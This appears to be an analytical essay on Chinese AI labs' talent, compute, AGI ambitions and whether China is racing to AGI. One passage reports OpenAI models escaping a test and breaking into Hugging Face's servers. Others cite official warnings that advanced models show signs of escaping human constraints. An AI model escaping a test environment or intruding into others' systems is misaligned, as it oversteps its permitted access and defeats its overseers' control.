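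These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the ministry that Bloomberg contacted did not reply. Nobody outside the government knows how many employees the limits cover. Since 15 September, separate public rules have let the authorities stop people from leaving China if they consider them a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

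Chinese officials had become more worried about losing technology after Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Regulators objected that Manus had taken 40 core technical staff and related data with it, and the government eventually ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Travel limits probably hurt companies that hire returnees more than those that hire new graduates. A researcher in California considering an offer from Tencent now has to ask whether leaving China again would require permission, and perhaps whether family members would need it too. A graduate in Hangzhou already lives under Chinese law, though an ambitious one may go abroad early, before becoming important enough to need approval. Damien Ma, who directs the think tank Carnegie China, told Lianhe Zaobao that incentives would work far better than restrictions.

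### Whether the talent gap is a compute gap

If Liang is right that differences in talent come down to computing power, the reason may be that equally able graduates gain experience faster when they have more chips. Researchers at leading labs including Alibaba and Zhipu told the Wall Street Journal that they often get a fifth of the high-end chips available to their peers at OpenAI and Google. If an experiment takes an American researcher a week, it could take a Chinese researcher with a fifth of the chips five weeks. The American would then finish about 50 experiments in a year and the Chinese researcher about ten.

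The counts of top researchers partly support Liang. If China now employs more of them than the United States does, a shortage of talent cannot easily explain why its models trail. But counts based on published papers favour China, because many of the best researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic may publish little.

Access to computing power explains less about where researchers choose to live. The American chip controls began in 2022, yet China's share of top researchers rose by more than 13 percentage points over the next three years. If access to chips had been the deciding factor, more researchers should have left. Pay, visas, family and the chance to run a team may have mattered more. The AI scientist Zhu Song-Chun, who returned to China in 2020 after 28 years in America, told a friend that China had given him resources he could never have had in America, according to a Guardian report that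 Liu cites.

MiroMind, a company backed by the entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, arranged work visas in Japan and Singapore for some of its Chinese researchers so that they could use computing power overseas. After the company received a regulatory warning in March 2026, Chen separated its Chinese and global businesses and banned them from sharing code. MiroMind's co-founder Dai Jifeng, a Tsinghua professor who had opposed moving staff, left the company.

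More chips would not close the experience gap immediately. Until DeepSeek has enough chips to train a model of the largest American size, its graduates cannot learn at home how such a run goes wrong. Returnees who have worked on one at Google or OpenAI may already know. Hiring graduates has worked well for DeepSeek on inventions that a small team could test with little compute, such as its attention design.

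## What Chinese labs say about reaching artificial general intelligence

DeepSeek attracts researchers partly by telling them it is working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and several of its Chinese competitors name the same goal. The term generally means AI that can do most of the mental work humans can do. The labs' leaders mean different things by it, and what they say about it depends partly on their audience.

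### What the leaders have said

Liang Wenfeng described DeepSeek's route to general intelligence at a May 2026 meeting with investors, whose transcript later leaked. DeepSeek had already trained models to reason step by step and was building a coding agent. He wanted to solve continual learning next, because a model that keeps learning would greatly speed up DeepSeek's research. General intelligence would then follow easily, he said in The Low Down's translation, whereas building it by hand from labelled data was tiring and yielded little for the effort. He expected DeepSeek to eventually make robots, since people's needs, such as food and shelter, are physical.

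Liang wants each model to help build the next. He was "quite certain" that the company needed AI's help to build AGI, though so far its models could do this work only alongside people. He did not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but thought progress could accelerate as AI speeds up AI research.

Tang Jie of Zhipu told researchers at the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026 that a model develops like a child, first memorising and then reasoning. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said people are still far better than models at combining sight, sound and touch, at remembering and continuing to learn, and at reflecting on themselves. He hoped that new model designs and continual learning might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans". He also said that AI would have an occupation once it could finish long tasks.

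Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave a mostly technical talk at the same summit about making better use of training data and handling longer texts. In ChinaTalk's summary, he did not define AGI, but he explained why he wanted it by quoting a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot. The reason given there for continuing was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

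At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu called AGI a certainty but only a beginning. The end point, he said, was superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself and surpasses people. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team sounded more cautious at the January summit. He thought the technology was advancing steadily, though people experienced it as sudden leaps, and he expected a breakthrough in memory to take at least another year. But Lin also predicted that "AI training AI" would become a reality, according to the AI-written digest attached to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026).

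MiniMax gives the most explicit definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Xue (2026), a MiniMax vice president, told the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University that the company had always defined AGI as an agent that can pass generalised Turing tests. In the original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. MiniMax's version also covers images, video and sound, which is why the company has built models for all three.

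Xue divided progress into five levels, which closely resemble a scale that OpenAI adopted in 2024. Models at the first level can chat, those at the second can reason, and those at the third can plan a task and deliver the result. Models at the fourth level can innovate, and those at the fifth can run a large organisation. Xue thought models were close to the third level in coding, and expected them to reach top professional standards in office work within one to two years. None of the other speakers came closer to giving a timetable, but Xue's forecast covers only one step towards AGI.

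Xue also said that MiniMax's mission was "not to become a super-intelligent machine or system" but to share the benefits of AI with everyone. That differs from the goal Alibaba's chief executive has stated publicly.

### A model that writes its successor but cannot learn on the job

A model whose parameters stay fixed after training could still write the code for its own successor. It might work brilliantly on a project for a day, but a month later it would have learned nothing from the experience. This is close to reality. At the January summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Claude had already written 95 percent of the code for its own project.

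Nobody put this case to the four speakers in the table, so the verdicts are inferences from what they said about AGI or learning.

| Speaker | What he looks for | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, DeepSeek | Continual learning first, with general intelligence following from it | Not AGI, though it already does the job he most wants AGI to do |
| Tang, Zhipu | The human abilities that models lack, including memory and continual learning | Not AGI, though it could be superintelligent in his sense of beating people "in certain areas" |
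| Xue, MiniMax | Passing as human in text, images and sound | Possibly AGI, if it can handle images and sound too |
| Yao, Tencent | Learning by the whole system, meaning the model and the code around it | Already learning by itself, in a limited way |

Yao gave no definition of AGI, but his view of learning is the broadest. Liang and Tang want the model itself to learn, whereas Yao treats the model and its surrounding code as one system, which learns when the model improves the code, even if the model's parameters never change. He thought such learning had already begun and would grow gradually.

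Xue's verdict depends on how long the test lasts. A judge may not notice in an hour's conversation that the model cannot learn, but over a month of working together would see it repeat mistakes that a new employee would stop making. MiniMax's definition does not specify how long the test should last, so a company using it could announce AGI well before one using Tang's.

The case also casts doubt on Liang's order of steps, which puts continual learning first because it would speed up research. If a model with fixed parameters can already write a better successor, research may speed up without continual learning, and a lab that has scaled up a coding agent could achieve that speedup before one that waits for a new way of learning.

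### Whether China is racing to AGI

The goals of Chinese labs matter in Washington because they affect whether Americans think they can slow AI development. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common argument that America must slow AI development before a machine escapes human control, but can't do so unless China does, and China won't. Thompson adds that several AI experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and matters more than other uses of AI.

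Those who doubt that China is racing to AGI point to its policies, which put using AI across the economy first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus partly to constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's priorities, and argues that Chinese developers are racing to make other kinds of progress. Gul takes a similar view.

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 mostly supports this view. He asked how people should get along with thinking machines and how everyone could benefit from AI as inequalities grew. He made four proposals, on open innovation, safety, respect for different cultures and global governance, and did not name AGI as a goal in any of them. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took Xi's support for open-source AI as a sign that Beijing was not ready to abandon open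 source, even though releasing models becomes riskier as they get stronger.

But Xi also spoke of "loss of control", apparently for the first time about AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies. She could not tell whether he meant AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, which is how AI safety researchers abroad use the term. In Chinese policy, control can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thought Chinese officials had seen the dangers of the strongest models as remote while China's models lagged, and were paying more attention as China's models approached the frontier.

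China's AI labs provide better evidence than its government that the country is racing toward AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Yao has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that leading labs slow down, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, resisted, saying that until a model reaches true AGI, discussions of its safety may still concern low-level problems, according to OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026). Zhipu raised about $5 billion in the same weeks.

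Beijing also wants faster progress in AI generally. Yu Xiaohui, then president of a state research academy, wrote in May in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that Xi considered accelerating AI development a strategic question for the country. But this goal is much broader than building AGI and can include better factory robots and cheaper chatbots.

Both sides have cited a later essay in the same journal, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published on 16 November 2026. It states that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. The term usually means a rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself, but some Chinese readers think the essay means a looser "burst" of intelligence. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan,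 who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay about international rules. It follows examples of forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants countries to draw red lines, share safety tools and keep AI under human control while leaving companies room to experiment. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for export controls and does not ask anyone to slow down. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

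Chinese officials had also raised the idea before. In 2025 the cyberspace regulator warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could lead AI to compete with humanity for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, Zhong Yan discussed loss of control on *Qiushi*'s website, partly blaming America's market-first approach and arguing that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. The November essay matters mainly because it put the idea in the printed journal.

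The essay is also weak evidence of a race. Qing Yuan argues that countries should manage the danger of an intelligence explosion together, although a government that expects one might want to reach it first. Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

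State media have occasionally gone further. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview arguing that it is better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety, and that countries with advanced AI have the greater duty to prevent reckless development. That principle burdens China less while the United States leads, but it would burden China more if Chinese labs caught up.

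Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have become "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect machines to match people but not far surpass them. This description fits MiniMax, and perhaps Tang, who talked of machines a little stronger than humans. It fits Wu of Alibaba poorly. It doesn't fit Liang well either, because he told investors that AI could go beyond human knowledge, as the Go program AlphaGo did when it found a move no expert would have played.

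Much of the dispute over whether China is racing to AGI comes from treating the labs and the state as one actor. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all say they are trying to build AGI. A government that shared the goal and wanted to reach it quickly would probably concentrate scarce chips in one or two labs. So far Huawei has spread its chips among many customers. If Beijing pooled chips for a single lab, the case that the state is racing would be much stronger.

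Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. A Chinese founder's promise of AGI can therefore strengthen the American case for hurrying, whether or not the founder's lab is close to building it.

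### How the claims help the labs

Founders who talk about AGI may believe in it, but the talk also helps them recruit, especially if pay is low. Qian estimates that salaries at Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of those at American labs, although the largest Chinese companies now match American offers for some senior researchers.

Xue also made a commercial argument to investors, saying that every jump in a model's intelligence creates a new market instead of taking a share of an old one. He pointed out that people had once estimated the market for AI coding from the salaries of 30 million programmers, before anyone could write software by describing it. If he is right, MiniMax may be making a good investment by spending far more on training than it earns, and it needs its shareholders to believe that.

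MiniMax's promise to share AI with everyone also fits well with Xi's talk of shared prosperity and human control. The company says the slogan dates from its founding in 2022, in which case it was not written for the 2026 speech. Disowning superintelligence may be a more deliberate match, since Chinese officials have been warning about machines that escape control, and those officials can delay a company's products or share sales. But Xue gave the talk at an international forum, where many listeners may have had the same worry.

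Admitting to being behind can help a lab too. Liang and Tang have both blamed a shortage of advanced chips, which gives investors a reason to pay for more and officials a reason to support domestic ones. Admitting the gap may also make Chinese labs seem less threatening to Washington, though American controls became stricter in 2026.

Being behind can even be a lab's excuse for not worrying about safety. Some engineers at leading Chinese labs told Mint that the technology was too new for an existential threat to feel close. Qian told the newspaper that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced, and that Chinese researchers are less used to assessing effects on society. Her first point is reasonable, but Chinese labs release model weights, which nobody can recall afterward, so they cannot safely leave all of this work to American labs.

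Tang's warning of a widening gap is more believable because it could have harmed him. He gave it just after Zhipu's shares began trading, when he had good reason to sound confident. Liang's admission is weaker evidence because he made it in private to investors whose money would buy chips.

### Three tests of sincerity

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its aims than its founder's statements. The table applies three tests to DeepSeek and to Zhipu, the publicly listed company that talks most about AGI.

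| Test | DeepSeek | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue it gives up | Possibly several hundred million dollars a year from low prices | Little that outsiders can see |
| Resources for research | Unpublished | About three times what it spends on serving customers |
| Projects it refuses | Video and 3D generation, and for now world models | In 2019, two established lines of research |

Liang claimed that DeepSeek's customers would use almost as much if it doubled its prices. He expected business sales of a few hundred million dollars in 2026, so doubling prices would have brought in nearly the same amount again. DeepSeek raised the price of its flagship models in August, which probably reduced the revenue it was giving up. Even at $500 million a year, that forgone revenue would equal only about 2 percent of the roughly $23 billion DeepSeek raised in 2026. Investors value the company at hundreds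 of times its revenue, which makes it much easier to give up sales.

Zhipu has accepted a lower profit on each sale, but in order to sell more access to its models.

No lab publishes the share of its compute that goes to research, so the second test has to compare spending instead. Zhipu's gross margin of 26.4 percent implies that it spent about $105 million on providing its services in the first half of 2026, against $317 million on research and development. The research figure includes salaries, and the services figure includes staff who install models for clients, so the ratio for chips alone could be quite different. Still, Zhipu is clearly spending heavily on research rather than just selling its existing models.

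DeepSeek does best on the third test. Liang refused to pursue video and put off specialised agents. He also did not prioritise fixing models' tendency to make things up, which he regarded as a product problem that better post-training could solve. A company that mainly wanted business customers would be unlikely to leave that for later.

Zhipu's clearest example of turning down other work came in 2019, long before it had shareholders. Tang's laboratory was doing well internationally in graph neural networks, which learn from connections between things, and in knowledge graphs, which store facts as such connections. Tang paused both to work on large models. That was a real sacrifice for an academic team, but it is weak evidence of how Zhipu would now choose between AGI and its shareholders' wishes.

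These tests measure commitment to research better than commitment to AGI. A company that only wanted to sell cheap answers would also have good reason to develop DeepSeek's memory-saving attention, and one that only wanted to sell coding tools would also spend heavily on the next base model. Continual learning is a better test of commitment to AGI, because both founders consider it important and neither can sell it yet.

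By that measure DeepSeek looks less single-minded. Liang said few people worked on continual learning and it didn't need anyone full-time, while about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He may be right that more staff would not help, but investors can't easily tell whether DeepSeek is waiting for a good idea or has put the problem aside.

According to OhmyNews, Zhipu raised the $5 billion for computing infrastructure, its next base model and a fully self-learning system. Outsiders can check whether it spends the money as promised. The base model is already late and Zhipu is short of chips, so its managers will be tempted to delay the self-learning system. If they fund it anyway and publish what they find, that will be better evidence of Zhipu's aims than any of Tang's speeches.
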